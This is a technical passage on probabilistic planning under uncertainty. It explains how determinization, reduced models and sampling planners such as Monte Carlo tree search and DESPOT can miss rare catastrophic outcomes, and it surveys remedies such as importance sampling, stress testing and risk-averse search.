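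Even this version goes wrong when an action can succeed in several ways. Suppose one action reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and is otherwise fatal. Another has three good outcomes, each with probability 0.3, and a 0.1 chance of death. The second action succeeds 90% of the time, but the planner chooses the first because it compares 0.5 with 0.3 and never adds the probabilities of the three good outcomes.

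### The triangle of roads

The best-known probabilistically interesting problem is the triangle tireworld. A car must drive between two corners of a triangular road network, and it may get a flat tire each time it arrives somewhere. The short road has no spares, but a longer one has a spare at every stop.

Suppose the short road takes three moves, with two stops on the way, and the long road takes six moves, with five stops. The probability of a flat tire on arrival at each stop is 0.4. The car gets through on the short road only if it has no flat at either stop, which has probability $0.6^2 = 0.36$. On the long road it always gets through, with about two tire changes on average. If each move and each tire change costs 1 and being stranded costs 500, the expected cost is about 322 for the short road and 8 for the long one. Because the tire most likely stays intact on any given move, most-likely-outcome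 determinization gives the short road a cost of 3 and the long road a cost of 6, so the planner takes the short road.

*Planning Under Uncertainty Using Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2014) tested this determinization on ten triangles of increasing size. The planner reached the goal in 60% of runs on the smallest triangle, 15%, 4% and 2% on the next three, and never on the remaining six. This steep fall would be expected if larger triangles have more stops without spares, because each such stop multiplies the chance of success by 0.6.

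*Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* also tests the opposite assumption, that every move causes a flat tire. With this model, the car reached the goal in every run on all ten triangles. The model treats the car as stranded at any stop without a spare, so the only plan that reaches the goal follows the road with spares. The paper reports that the resulting policy is optimal for triangles of every size. The model predicts the wrong outcome for 60% of moves, but these errors don't make the planner choose the wrong route.

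This result qualifies Little and Thiebaux's argument. Determinization can discard vital information in problems that meet their conditions, but a planner that keeps only one outcome per action can still choose perfectly if it keeps the right one.

In the same paper's version of the problem, a flat tire had a probability of 0.5, so neither outcome was more likely and FF-Replan had to break the tie. It succeeded every time, but the paper notes that a different tie-break would probably have led to a much lower success rate.

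### Choosing which outcome to keep

Pineda and Zilberstein found that planning for the worst outcome works poorly on the racetrack, another standard benchmark. A car on a grid has to reach a finish line in as few moves as possible, and it sometimes slips or accelerates in the wrong direction. They found no simple rule for choosing which outcome to keep that worked on every problem, since keeping the most likely outcome was better for stacking blocks and keeping the least likely was better for an air-travel problem.

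On the racetrack, even the best determinization raised the expected cost 14% to 29% above the optimum, depending on the finish line. The best model with two outcomes per action raised it only 1% to 7%. With one outcome per action, the model can include either what usually happens or what might go wrong, so the planner cannot weigh one against the other.

Outcomes also interact, which makes it risky to test them one at a time. In a small example from Pineda and Zilberstein, action A leads to a further cost of 10 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1, while action B leads to a further cost of 5 or 95 with equal probability. Each action itself costs 1, so the true expected cost is 20 for A and 51 for B, and the agent should choose A.

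Suppose the reduced model has only A's bad outcome and B's good one, so the planner chooses B. If an engineer adds A's good outcome, the planner still chooses B, which appears to cost only 6, and the engineer may conclude that the added outcome doesn't matter. But if the model already includes both outcomes of B, adding A's good outcome makes the planner switch to A and saves 31. Ma and colleagues' test, which adds or removes one branch and checks whether the ranking changes, can therefore miss an important omission when another omission hides its effect.

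A program can search for a good determinization. The procedure in *Generalizing the Role of Determinization* takes the smallest problem in a domain, simulates the planner with every choice of outcomes, and keeps the choice with the highest success rate, breaking ties by lowest cost. Searching and then solving that small problem took about two minutes at most in total, and the selected determinization also worked on large triangle problems. The search helps only if the small problem contains the same dangers as the large ones. Somebody also still has to write the full model, because the simulator uses the outcomes that the planner will later ignore.

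Some current planners replace uncertain quantities with their averages. In *JaxPlan and GurobiPlan*, Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner (2024) describe determinize-and-replan methods as strong baselines even for problems with continuous quantities such as position and speed. Their GurobiPlan replaces a yes-or-no event of probability 0.1 with the number 0.1. This could work well for the pavement robot, because a tenth of a slide with a penalty of 50 adds the correct 5 units. But if the robot's sideways drift averages zero and occasionally exceeds the 30 centimeters to the curb, the averaged model contains no drift, and the robot never leaves the pavement in that model.

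### Planning for surprises in advance

Researchers have also tried to repair determinization by considering several futures or by preparing for departures from the plan. In one approach, planning in hindsight, the planner draws a set of random futures, each of which fixes in advance how every action will turn out at every step. FF then solves each future as a problem without uncertainty, and the planner combines the resulting costs to compare actions. Bad outcomes can affect the choice because they occur in some of the futures.

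The weakness is that the planner solves each future as if it knew what was coming. Suppose the robot can take a safe route with a cost of 20 or a shortcut with a cost of 5 that ends at two identical alleys. One alley, equally likely to be either, has a hidden drop that would destroy the robot. In every sampled future the planner knows which alley is safe, so the shortcut appears to cost 5 and never fail. The real robot falls half the time. Drawing more futures does not help, because the averages settle on the wrong answer. In general, for policies $\pi$ and futures $f$,

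$$\mathbb{E}_f\Big[\min_\pi C(\pi,f)\Big] \;\le\; \min_\pi \mathbb{E}_f\big[C(\pi,f)\big]$$

The left side is the average cost when the agent can choose the best policy for each future. The right side is the lowest average cost when it has to commit to one policy without knowing the future. Hindsight planning computes the left side, so it underestimates the cost wherever achieving it would require information the agent doesn't have. Yoon and colleagues still expected hindsight planning to be more robust than FF-Replan, which in its all-outcomes version plans as if it could choose the outcome of each action.

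RFF, a planner by Teichteil-Königsbuch, Infantes and Kuter, won the 2008 competition by extending the plan before the agent starts to move. It first makes a determinized plan, then looks for states the agent could reach if something went wrong. It plans from some of those states and repeats this until the probability of reaching a state with no planned action falls below a threshold.

That threshold, set at 0.2 in the experiments in *Generalizing the Role of Determinization*, takes no account of harm. A pavement robot travelling one stretch at high speed has a 10% chance of sliding into the street. This is below the threshold, so RFF would stop planning there, with a fast plan and no instructions for what to do in the street. Over ten stretches the chance of a slide rises to 65%, and RFF would add instructions for some of the slides. Those instructions are useful, but each partial plan still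 comes from a determinized model in which low speed has no advantage. On the 2008 exploding-block problems, RFF succeeded in 187 of 500 attempts, the same number as the most-likely-outcome version of FF-Replan.

Pineda and Zilberstein's reduced models plan for up to $k$ exceptions, and the value of $k$ also affects whether the agent still has a plan after an exception occurs. With $k = 0$ it has none, so in the racetrack experiments the researchers had to give the car an emergency routine that stopped it while it replanned. With $k = 1$, the plan still contains an action for the state the car enters after the exception, so the planner can work on a new plan while the car carries out that action.

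They counted each move as one second and added the time the car spent waiting for a plan. With one main outcome and $k = 1$, the total time was within 4% of a theoretical lower bound, while with determinization it exceeded the bound by at least 30%. Planning delays averaged 19 to 106 milliseconds, compared with 3.5 to 4.9 seconds for a search of the full model. They assumed that a new plan would always be ready within the one second a move takes, and a car with a slower planner would lose some of this protection.

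A planner with $k = 1$ also cannot account for a disaster that requires two exceptions. Suppose the robot is in danger only if it slides and its brakes then fail. The model includes the slide but rules out a brake failure after it. The planner resets its count after the slide and can then plan for brake failure, but the robot is already in the street.

In the exploding blocks domain, with $k = 0$ and the best determinization the search could find, the planner solved only 3 of the 10 problems even once. It succeeded in 214 of 500 attempts with $k = 1$ and in 252 with $k = 3$. That was more than RFF or either version of FF-Replan achieved, but the planner still failed about half the time. The paper also notes that one can construct problems in which increasing $k$ produces a worse plan.

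In *From FOND to Robust Probabilistic Planning*, Camacho, Muise and McIlraith maximize the probability of reaching the goal and look for compact policies that bypass avoidable dead ends. In *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees*, Schmalz observes that current replanners cannot ensure that their solutions reach the goal, and introduces one that uses methods from operations research to provide guarantees.

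### Counting replans in unsafe states

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein counted how often an agent entered a state marked as unsafe for replanning and had no action ready. Success rates and costs do not capture this, because a robot that stands in traffic while it computes a new plan, and then returns safely to the pavement, still counts as a success.

They had already explored two other ideas with a colleague. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Shenoy (2018), in *Planning Using a Portfolio of Reduced Models*, proposed using more outcomes in some states than in others. They also proposed keeping the reduced model but raising the cost of each action to account for the outcomes it leaves out:

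$$C'(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\sum_{s'\in\theta'(s,a)}T'(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the true expected cost of taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum is the part of that cost the reduced model already includes. In the original pavement example, the goal lies at the end of the stretch and has a value of zero. The adjusted costs are therefore 6 for high speed and 3 for low speed, so a planner chooses low speed even if its model leaves out the slide.

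Calculating the exact adjustments requires solving the full problem, which the simplified model is meant to avoid, so the researchers estimated them from small sample problems. The adjusted costs lead the robot to choose the right speed, but they don't give it a plan for when it slides into the street. This still happens 2% of the time at the slow speed, and the robot then has to replan in traffic.

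The 2019 experiment addressed this second problem. It compared three reduced models:

- The one-outcome model kept the most likely outcome of each action.
- The two-outcome model kept two outcomes of each action, selected by a greedy rule.
- The selective model used the full model in states that had an estimated chance of at least 25% of leading to an unsafe state, and the most likely outcome everywhere else. The researchers estimated this chance from thirty small samples of each problem.

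The selective model adds detail to the states that lead to danger. A planner prepares actions only for states that it can reach in its model, so adding detail only to the dangerous states would come too late. If the model of driving on the pavement leaves out the slide, the street never appears in the plan, however accurately the model describes traffic.

The researchers tested the three models in three domains, with 100 trials of planning and execution:

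- An electric car charged and sold power back to the grid while parked, without knowing exactly when its owner would leave. The 25 test cases came from four months of charging records at an American university, with longer parking times. The danger was that the owner would return to a car without enough charge.
- A racing car had a 10% chance of slipping and a 20% chance of accelerating differently than intended. The features that marked unsafe states included walls, potholes and movement away from the goal.
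- A boat crossed a grid to the opposite corner or to the middle while the wind changed at random. The marked features were the angle between the boat's course and the wind, and movement away from the goal.

The table shows results for selected problems. Each cell lists the results for the one-outcome, two-outcome and selective models, in that order. Extra cost is relative to the optimal policy, and time saved is relative to solving the full problem.

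| Problem | Average unsafe replans | Extra cost (%) | Time saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car charging, first reward function | 12.91 / 7.16 / 0 | 28.17 / 48.42 / 7.04 | 31.03 / 15.96 / 21.47 |
| Sailing-20, corner | 51.4 / 30.26 / 0 | 76.79 / 31.83 / 7.11 | 92.86 / 49.68 / 85.72 |
| Sailing-40, middle | 9.59 / 33.15 / 1.11 | 65.64 / 37.75 / 3.08 | 94.56 / 88.86 / 85.01 |
| Racetrack-Ring-5 | 26.20 / 11.58 / 17.00 | 58.25 / 30.45 / 17.17 | 99.55 / 82.91 / 94.35 |
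| Racetrack-Ring-6 | 28.00 / 3.33 / 3.28 | 30.62 / 6.41 / 8.30 | 99.26 / 66.05 / 92.07 |

The selective model had the fewest unsafe replans in 13 of the 16 comparisons, tied for the fewest in another, and had none in car charging. It also kept most of the speed advantage. On the first sailing problem, it saved 86% of the planning time, compared with 93% for the one-outcome model, and cut the extra cost from 77% to 7%. The time savings in car charging were smaller, at 21% to 46%.

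In two sailing problems, adding a second outcome increased unsafe replans, from 9.59 to 33.15 with the goal in the middle of the size-40 grid and from 13.51 to 15.98 with the goal in the corner. The extra outcome probably led the planner to prefer a different route, one with more hazards among the outcomes that the model still left out. With the goal in the middle, the extra cost fell from 66% to 38%, so an engineer who looked only at cost would have considered the second outcome a clear improvement.

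The selective model did not always perform best either. On Racetrack-Ring-5 it had 17.00 unsafe replans, compared with 11.58 for the two-outcome model, although the selective model's extra cost was lower. It also did slightly worse on one of the square tracks, with 0.20 unsafe replans compared with 0. On Racetrack-Ring-6 the two models were nearly equal.

The 25% cutoff may be a weakness because it again depends on probability and not on harm. The pavement robot has a 10% chance of sliding on a single stretch at high speed, so a planner that estimated the risk over one stretch would use the one-outcome model and miss the slide. Over three stretches the chance is 27%, just above the cutoff, so the planner would use the full model. Lowering the cutoff would catch more dangers, but the planner would use the full model more often and save less time.

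The counts also depend on what people marked as unsafe. Entering a marked state without a plan is not necessarily an accident, and in the sailing problems one of the warning signs was that the boat was moving away from its goal. More importantly, the selective model adds detail only near dangers that somebody has described. If nobody had marked the street as unsafe, the pavement robot would use the one-outcome model on every stretch. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein proposed learning the risky features from sampled problems or human demonstrations. This would reduce the need for people to specify those features, but the planner would then depend on whether the samples contain the danger.

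## Simulation experiments with planners that sample possible futures

Determinization removes the same outcomes on every run. When a planner instead samples futures from the full model, whether a hazard can affect its choice depends on chance, the number of samples, and the rule that allocates them.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search is one of the most widely used sampling planners. It starts from the current state and builds a tree of possible actions and results, one simulated future at a time. Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events*, divide each round into four stages:

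1. Selection: the search moves down the tree, taking the action with the highest score at each step, until it reaches the edge.
2. Expansion: it adds a new state there.
3. Evaluation: it plays out the rest of the future from the new state with a simple default policy, such as acting at random.
4. Backup: it adds the total reward to the running averages of the states and actions along the path.

After many rounds, the planner typically takes the action with the best average. The score in the first stage usually comes from the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule:

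$$Q(s,a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average reward so far from taking action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the action there. The first term favors actions that have earned high rewards, and the second favors actions the search has rarely tried. The exploration constant $C$ balances the two. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) gives $\sqrt{2}$ as a typical value when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

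Most of the simulated futures therefore follow the actions that look best so far. If an action looks good only because its disaster has not come up yet, the search keeps sampling it and will probably find the disaster given enough time. The opposite mistake lasts longer, because a good action that happens to produce a disaster in an early sample gets a poor average, and the search may hardly try it again. The search can also miss a hazard several steps ahead because few simulated futures reach it, which is how tree search falls into traps in board games.

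### Planning against a fixed set of scenarios

Many agents cannot observe their state directly. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models this situation. The agent keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in, and updates the belief after each observation. POMCP is a version of Monte Carlo tree search for POMDPs.

DESPOT, described in full by Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016), draws $K$ scenarios before it searches. Each scenario is a starting state drawn from the belief, together with a list of random numbers that fix the outcome of every later chance event. DESPOT then looks for the single policy with the best average result over all $K$ scenarios. With 3 actions, 10 possible observations and a lookahead of 5 steps, a full tree has about 24 million branches at its deepest level, while a tree built from 500 scenarios has at most about 120,000.

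DESPOT therefore avoids the main fault of planning in hindsight. In the example with two identical alleys, it has to commit to one, and about half of its scenarios then end in the hidden drop. As $K$ grows, its choice converges on the best one. The survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) adds that planners that use scenarios focus less aggressively on promising branches than tree searches like POMCP do, which can help them avoid getting stuck.

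The scenarios still have to contain the hazard. The probability that all $K$ scenarios miss an event of probability $p$ is $(1-p)^K$, so a planner needs about $3/p$ scenarios for a 95% chance of including the event at least once. For a one-in-a-million event, that is about three million scenarios. Ye and colleagues report that 500 scenarios can work well on some very large problems, but that the number needed can grow exponentially in the worst case.

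A planner can also find a policy that does well in the scenarios it sampled but badly in others. To reduce this risk, Ye and colleagues subtract a penalty for the policy's size from its estimated value, so the planner chooses a more complicated policy only if its better results outweigh the larger penalty. This does not help when a disaster is missing from the scenarios, because the reckless policy is often very simple and so receives only a small penalty.

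### A tiger behind the right-hand door

Luo, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, built a small problem that isolates the effect of leaving a rare disaster out of the sampled futures. A tiger is behind the right door with probability 0.01 and behind the left door otherwise. Opening the door with the tiger brings a penalty of 10,000 if it is the right door and 100 if it is the left. The left door is still a poor choice, because the tiger is nearly always there. Opening the door without the tiger brings a reward of 10. The agent can also listen, for a penalty of 1, and hears the correct side 85% of the time.

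If the agent opens the right door at once, the expected value is $0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 10{,}000 \approx -90$. Suppose it listens first and hears the tiger on the left, which is reassuring. The probability that the tiger is really on the right falls to

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.15}{0.01\times 0.15+0.99\times 0.85}\approx 0.0018$$

and opening the right door is now worth about −7.8. After a second reassuring sound it is worth about +6.9.

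| Reassuring sounds | Probability of tiger on the right | Value of opening right door | Chance that 500 samples contain no such tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | −90 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.18% | −7.8 | 41% |
| 2 | 0.03% | +6.9 | 85% |

The planner is most likely to go wrong after one sound. At the start, 500 samples almost always include the tiger on the right, and after two sounds the agent can reasonably open the door anyway. But after one sound, the samples leave out that possibility 41% of the time, so the planner calculates a guaranteed gain of 10. As evidence makes a disaster less likely, the samples can omit it before it is safe to ignore.

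If exactly one of the 500 samples has the tiger on the right, the estimated value is about −10. The estimate is therefore either +10 or at most about −10, and never close to the true −7.8. Its average over many repetitions would be correct, but the planner acts on one set of samples.

Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal this. If a planner opened the door after one sound whenever none of its samples placed the tiger behind it, it would meet the tiger that way in about six of every 10,000 episodes, so a test of a few hundred episodes would probably show only gains.

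### Drawing dangerous futures more often

Importance sampling is a standard statistical remedy. The planner draws consequential outcomes more often than they really occur, then gives each draw less weight to compensate. If an outcome has true probability $p$ and the planner draws it with probability $q$, each draw gets weight $p/q$.

For the tiger problem, Luo and colleagues' planner draws the tiger on the right 60% of the time instead of 1%. Each of those draws has a weight of $0.01/0.60$, or one sixtieth, and each of the others has a weight of $0.99/0.40$, or about 2.5. The expected value of opening the right door at once comes out the same as before:

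$$0.6\times\tfrac{1}{60}\times(-10{,}000)+0.4\times 2.475\times 10\approx -90$$

Small samples reveal the danger much more reliably with importance sampling. With ordinary sampling, 32 draws at the start miss the tiger on the right 72% of the time, while the same number of draws with importance sampling almost never miss it.

Luo and colleagues derive the best sampling probabilities for estimating the value of a given policy. If $v$ is the total reward that follows from state $s$, then

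$$q(s)\;\propto\; p(s)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[v\mid s]^2+\mathrm{Var}(v\mid s)}$$

A state gets more draws if its results are large or highly variable, so the rule accounts for the size of the harm, which a cutoff on probability alone ignores. If the planner reapplies the rule after one reassuring sound, about 21% of its draws still place the tiger on the right, and a set of 32 draws misses that possibility less than 0.1% of the time.

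Luo and colleagues compared their planner, IS-DESPOT, with DESPOT and POMCP on five problems, allowing one second of planning per move. The DESPOT planners used 500 scenarios, except in Pocman, where they used 100. The table gives the average total reward, with later rewards discounted. The normalized version of IS-DESPOT divides by the sum of the weights, which slightly biases the estimates but often makes them less variable.

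| Problem | POMCP | DESPOT | IS-DESPOT | IS-DESPOT, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, rare on the right | −5.60 | −2.20 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Aircraft-style collision avoidance | −4.19 | −1.05 | −0.87 | −0.44 |
| Demining | −17.11 | −11.09 | −3.45 | −3.69 |
| RockSample | 15.32 | 18.37 | 18.30 | 18.68 |
| Pocman | 294.16 | 317.90 | 315.13 | 326.92 |

On the tiger problem, IS-DESPOT was close to optimal with 32 scenarios, while DESPOT did not reach that level even with 500. In Demining, a robot searches a 10-by-10 field in which each cell has a 5% chance of containing a mine. It earns 10 for each mine it reports correctly and loses 1,000 if it drives over one, which also ends the run. IS-DESPOT did better than DESPOT on this task because it hit fewer mines.

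RockSample, in which the agent collects valuable rocks and avoids worthless ones, is a useful control because no rare event has a large effect. Importance sampling made little difference there. It also does not help in the original version of the tiger problem, where the two doors are equally dangerous and equally likely to hide the tiger.

### Knowing where the danger is

IS-DESPOT comes with a guarantee like DESPOT's, but the possible error in a policy's estimated value is proportional to

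$$\frac{R_{\max}\,W_{\max}}{K},\qquad W_{\max}=\Big(\max\frac{p}{q}\Big)^{D}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the range of rewards at a single step, $D$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead, and the maximum covers every possible result of a step. In the tiger problem, $R_{\max}$ is about 10,000. Even without importance sampling, where $W_{\max}=1$, dividing by 500 scenarios leaves 20, and the other factors in the bound only increase it. The guarantee is therefore too loose to settle a choice between opening a door for 10 and listening for 1.

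Because of the power of $D$, modest distortions at each step can compound. Suppose the pavement robot's planner samples a slide at high speed half the time, although the true probability is 0.1. Each step without a slide then has a weight of $0.9/0.5=1.8$. Over ten steps, the maximum weight is $1.8^{10}$, or about 357, so the planner would need several hundred times as many scenarios for the same guarantee. IS-DESPOT did much better than this worst-case bound requires, but the bound shows why a planner cannot simply exaggerate every danger at every step.

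The planner also needs a way to determine which states should get extra draws. Luo and colleagues ran ordinary DESPOT 50,000 times in simulation for each problem, then recorded the average and variance of the rewards that followed different kinds of state. People still had to choose the features that defined those kinds, which in Demining were the number of unreported mines and the distance to the nearest mine.

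In Pocman, a maze game with ghosts, human intuition alone was not enough to noticeably improve the planner's score. The researchers reasoned that ghosts catching the agent was the rare, harmful event, so they made ghosts chase it more often at every distance in the sampled futures. This version scored 317.02, practically the same as DESPOT without importance sampling. The learned version, which raised the chance of a chase by different amounts at different distances, scored 326.92.

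Learning from simulations can also miss hazards. A hazard that occurs on average once in 100,000 runs has about a 61% chance of never appearing in 50,000 runs. The sampling rule multiplies by $p(s)$, so a hazard missing from the full model gets no extra draws, however harmful it would be.

Luo and colleagues also tested the method on a small self-driving vehicle among pedestrians. They could not collect enough driving data to learn where the danger was, so they studied near-collisions from earlier runs with DESPOT. The planner had failed to sample pedestrians who suddenly changed direction, pedestrians who walked straight into the vehicle, and brakes that failed several times in a row. They manually raised the sampling probability of all three.

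In the next test, a pedestrian walked toward a shop and then abruptly turned toward a garage. DESPOT sampled almost no scenarios that included the turn, so it accelerated and then needed an emergency stop. IS-DESPOT held its speed and slowed down in time. In 15,000 simulated trials of each planner, DESPOT's collision rate was nearly four times IS-DESPOT's, and their travel times were similar. Both planners collided in fewer than one trial in 1,000, so the comparison is based on a small number of crashes.

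Raising the collision penalty did little to reduce the collision rate in these simulations. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that DESPOT was not sampling the critical events, since a larger penalty has no effect on a plan if no sampled future contains a collision.

### When exploration suits only ordinary rewards

Sampling a disaster can also mislead a planner. Kim and colleagues studied this with a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options whose payoffs it must learn. One option usually loses about 30 and the other about 70, and each may also have a small chance of losing 1,000.

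Without disasters, a UCB rule with an exploration constant of 50 worked well. When each option had a 10% chance of disaster, the same rule picked the better option only about 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from random choice. A constant of 400 worked well with disasters but explored too much without them.

The disaster is equally likely under both options, so it barely affects which is better. The true averages are −127 and −163, and a planner that ignored the disaster would choose correctly. Random disasters make the difference of 36 hard to detect because each one changes an option's total by over 900. It takes about 500 tries of each option before the difference reaches twice its typical sampling error.

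Suppose the agent has tried each option ten times, and the better option has led to two disasters and the worse option to one. Their averages are −224 and −163, respectively. If those averages stay the same, a rule with $C=50$ will not return to the better option for nearly three million plays, while a rule with $C=400$ will return to it after about nine.

Kim and colleagues proposed two remedies. Adaptive UCB keeps both constants and learns from the results which one to use. The second adapts Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each action, given the agent's current uncertainty, and takes the action with the highest value. Their version estimates ordinary rewards and disasters separately, so a single disaster no longer distorts the estimate of ordinary rewards. Across many combinations of payoffs and probabilities, adaptive UCB beat the two standard methods in 73% of cases,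 and the modified Thompson sampling did so in 78%.

They then tested the methods inside tree search. In the simulation, one of five unmanned aircraft loses its GPS signal and has to find a new route. It receives a reward of 100 for each waypoint it passes and a penalty of 10,000 if it comes too close to another aircraft. The table's first results column compares each rule's return with the average for all six rules.

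| Search rule | Return relative to the average | Improvement with splitting |
|---|---|---|
| UCB, constant 100 | −72% | 7.5% |
| UCB, constant 10,000 | +17% | 7.6% |
| UCB, best single constant found | +18% | not reported |
| Adaptive UCB | +24% | 16% |
| Thompson sampling | −15% | 2.5% |
| Thompson sampling, disasters separate | +28% | 12% |

The constant of 100, which matches the size of the ordinary rewards, performed worst by far. Even the best single constant did slightly worse than adaptive UCB, which can explore heavily where aircraft are close together and less elsewhere. In a related test where a rover crossed a minefield, the search with the small constant remained much further from the best result than the others, even with up to 100,000 simulated futures per decision.

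The last column of the table shows the effect of splitting, a technique from the study of rare events. Whenever a simulated future comes within 500 feet of another aircraft, the planner makes two copies of it and continues each with fresh random draws. Any copy that comes within 200 feet splits again. The planner therefore examines more futures near a collision. It averages the results of the copies so that the extra copies do not make a collision look more likely than it is.

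Splitting improved every rule in the test, though it did little for the badly tuned UCB rule, and it added at most about 10% to the computing time. Kim and colleagues found that the results depend heavily on the chosen distances and numbers of copies. The method needs a disaster that develops through recognizable stages, as when two aircraft gradually converge. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the planner has no earlier stage at which to split. The returns combine waypoints and conflicts, so they do not show how many near-collisions each method prevented.

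### Searching for failures on purpose

People who test a planner face the same sampling problem, because random tests may never reach the rare situations in which the planner fails. Adaptive stress testing treats testing as a planning problem. A search algorithm controls the random events in a simulator and receives a reward for causing a failure, with a higher score for more probable events. It therefore looks for the most likely way the system could fail.

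Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They defined a near-collision as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A version of Monte Carlo tree search chose how the pilots flew when they were not following the system's advice. It found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. Given the same computing time, plain Monte Carlo sampling found none at any of the time limits they tried, while the tree search found more as the limit rose.

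The 18% should not be read as an accident rate, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to a conflict and the search then picked unfavorable events. Several of the near-collisions required pilots to maneuver sharply against the advice before obeying it, which pilots rarely do. In separate studies with millions of random encounters, ACAS X had 17% to 20% fewer near-collisions than the system it was due to replace. Guided search is better for finding out how failures happen, but random sampling is still better for estimating their frequency.

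In encounters among three aircraft, the search found cases in which the system coordinated the aircraft in pairs and gave conflicting instructions to all three. The aircraft ended up with the same climb rate and gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

Finding no failures in a search or in random tests proves little, because either may have missed one. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck as another vehicle cut into its lane. They added random errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. None of the 2,000 ordinary simulations produced a collision, but that result is still compatible with a collision rate of up to about one in 670.

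Two guided methods found collisions after 1,000 training runs each. Adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 further runs, but these tended to follow one pattern and required less likely sensor errors. Diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model to produce increasingly dangerous errors, caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and more likely to occur in practice. Four of the nine were physically unavoidable by the time braking was needed, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. A tester who compared only the number of collisions would choose adaptive stress testing and learn less about the more likely failures.

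### Keeping the whole distribution

Ordinary tree search keeps only the average return for each action, even when its samples include a disaster. Trinh and colleagues developed two planners that keep the distribution of returns. CATSO counts how many of an action's simulated returns fall near each point on a grid. PATSO stores the returns and merges similar ones when it runs short of memory. Both then choose actions by conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst share of outcomes.

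Trinh and colleagues tested them on five problems in which a risky option looks attractive on average. The table shows the average number of catastrophes in 200 evaluation runs and includes standard tree search with the UCB rule for comparison.

| Problem | Standard tree search | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure or safe reward | 119.84 | 0 | 0 |
| Maze with a guard | 61.70 | 1.32 | 0 |
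| Repeated betting | 21.12 | 2.02 | 8.46 |
| Shortcut past a cliff | 8.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Road network | 2.78 | 3.36 | 0 |

The new planners had fewer catastrophes in every problem except the road network, where CATSO had slightly more. Their caution can greatly reduce average reward. In the treasure problem, the gamble yields 500 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 10, for an average of 194, while the safe option yields 2. Standard tree search accounted for the risk and correctly rated the gamble as better on average. The new planners chose the safe option because they were optimizing a different objective.

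None of this helps a planner find a disaster it has not sampled. If 500 samples all miss the tiger, even the worst tenth of them averages 10. In the cliff problem, the rare event is a gust of wind with a 2% probability in each windy cell, and the planners simulated at least 10,000 futures, so they had plenty of chances to sample it. Trinh and colleagues attribute the improvement to keeping information about the tail, not to better exploration.

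CATSO could in principle do slightly better, because it starts with one imaginary observation at every point on its grid. If the grid extended down to −10,000, CATSO would give a disaster some weight before sampling one. In the experiments, however, the grid initially ran from 0 to 0.01 and expanded only to cover returns the search had already sampled.

Estimating the tail also takes far more samples than estimating an average. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, prove a guarantee for a search that limits the average cost over the worst share $\tau$ of outcomes. For a single cost scaled between 0 and 1, the number of visits it requires to each state in the tree is

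$$N\ge\frac{4\ln(2/\eta)}{\tau^2\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error and $\eta$ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\eta=0.05$, the worst 5% of outcomes requires about 590,000 visits, compared with about 1,500 for an ordinary average.

Zhang and colleagues also propose adding a safety margin to the estimated risk. The margin is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a state that the search has rarely visited counts as riskier than its samples alone would indicate, even if no sample contained a disaster. But the margin depends on the range of possible returns, so a designer who underestimates the worst possible loss will also set the margin too low.

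## Game and driving experiments with planners that search only promising branches

A planner that follows only promising branches can miss the same hazard on every run, while one that samples futures finds it on some runs and misses it on others. The first planner's misses can repeat because its own scores determine which branches it searches.

### How beam search loses a safe plan

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial plans at each step, and that number is the width of the beam.

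Suppose a robot has to get past a building site. It can squeeze along the fence, use the cycle lane, or cross to the opposite pavement. Crossing takes longest, but the other two routes become dangerous at the second step, where the fence runs beside an open trench and the cycle lane has fast traffic.

| First move | Cost after one step | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Squeeze along the fence | 1 | 31 |
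| Use the cycle lane | 2 | 22 |
| Cross to the opposite pavement | 4 | 5 |

With a width of 2, the planner discards the crossing after one step and chooses the cycle lane, but with a width of 3 it finds the crossing. Looking further ahead would not help the narrower search, because the planner never returns to a discarded plan. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) makes this criticism of beam search in language-model agents. The ranking uses only the scores of steps already taken, so information from later steps cannot change an early choice.

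The robot makes a poor choice here, but the planner predicts the cost of that choice correctly. A supervisor who saw the figure of 22 could stop the robot. The error is worse when the search drops something that an opponent or the environment might do. Let $V$ be the value to the agent, $A$ its possible actions and $O$ the possible replies, and let $A'$ and $O'$ be the ones the search keeps. Then

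$$\max_{a\in A'}V(a)\le\max_{a\in A}V(a),\qquad \min_{o\in O'}V(o)\ge\min_{o\in O}V(o)$$

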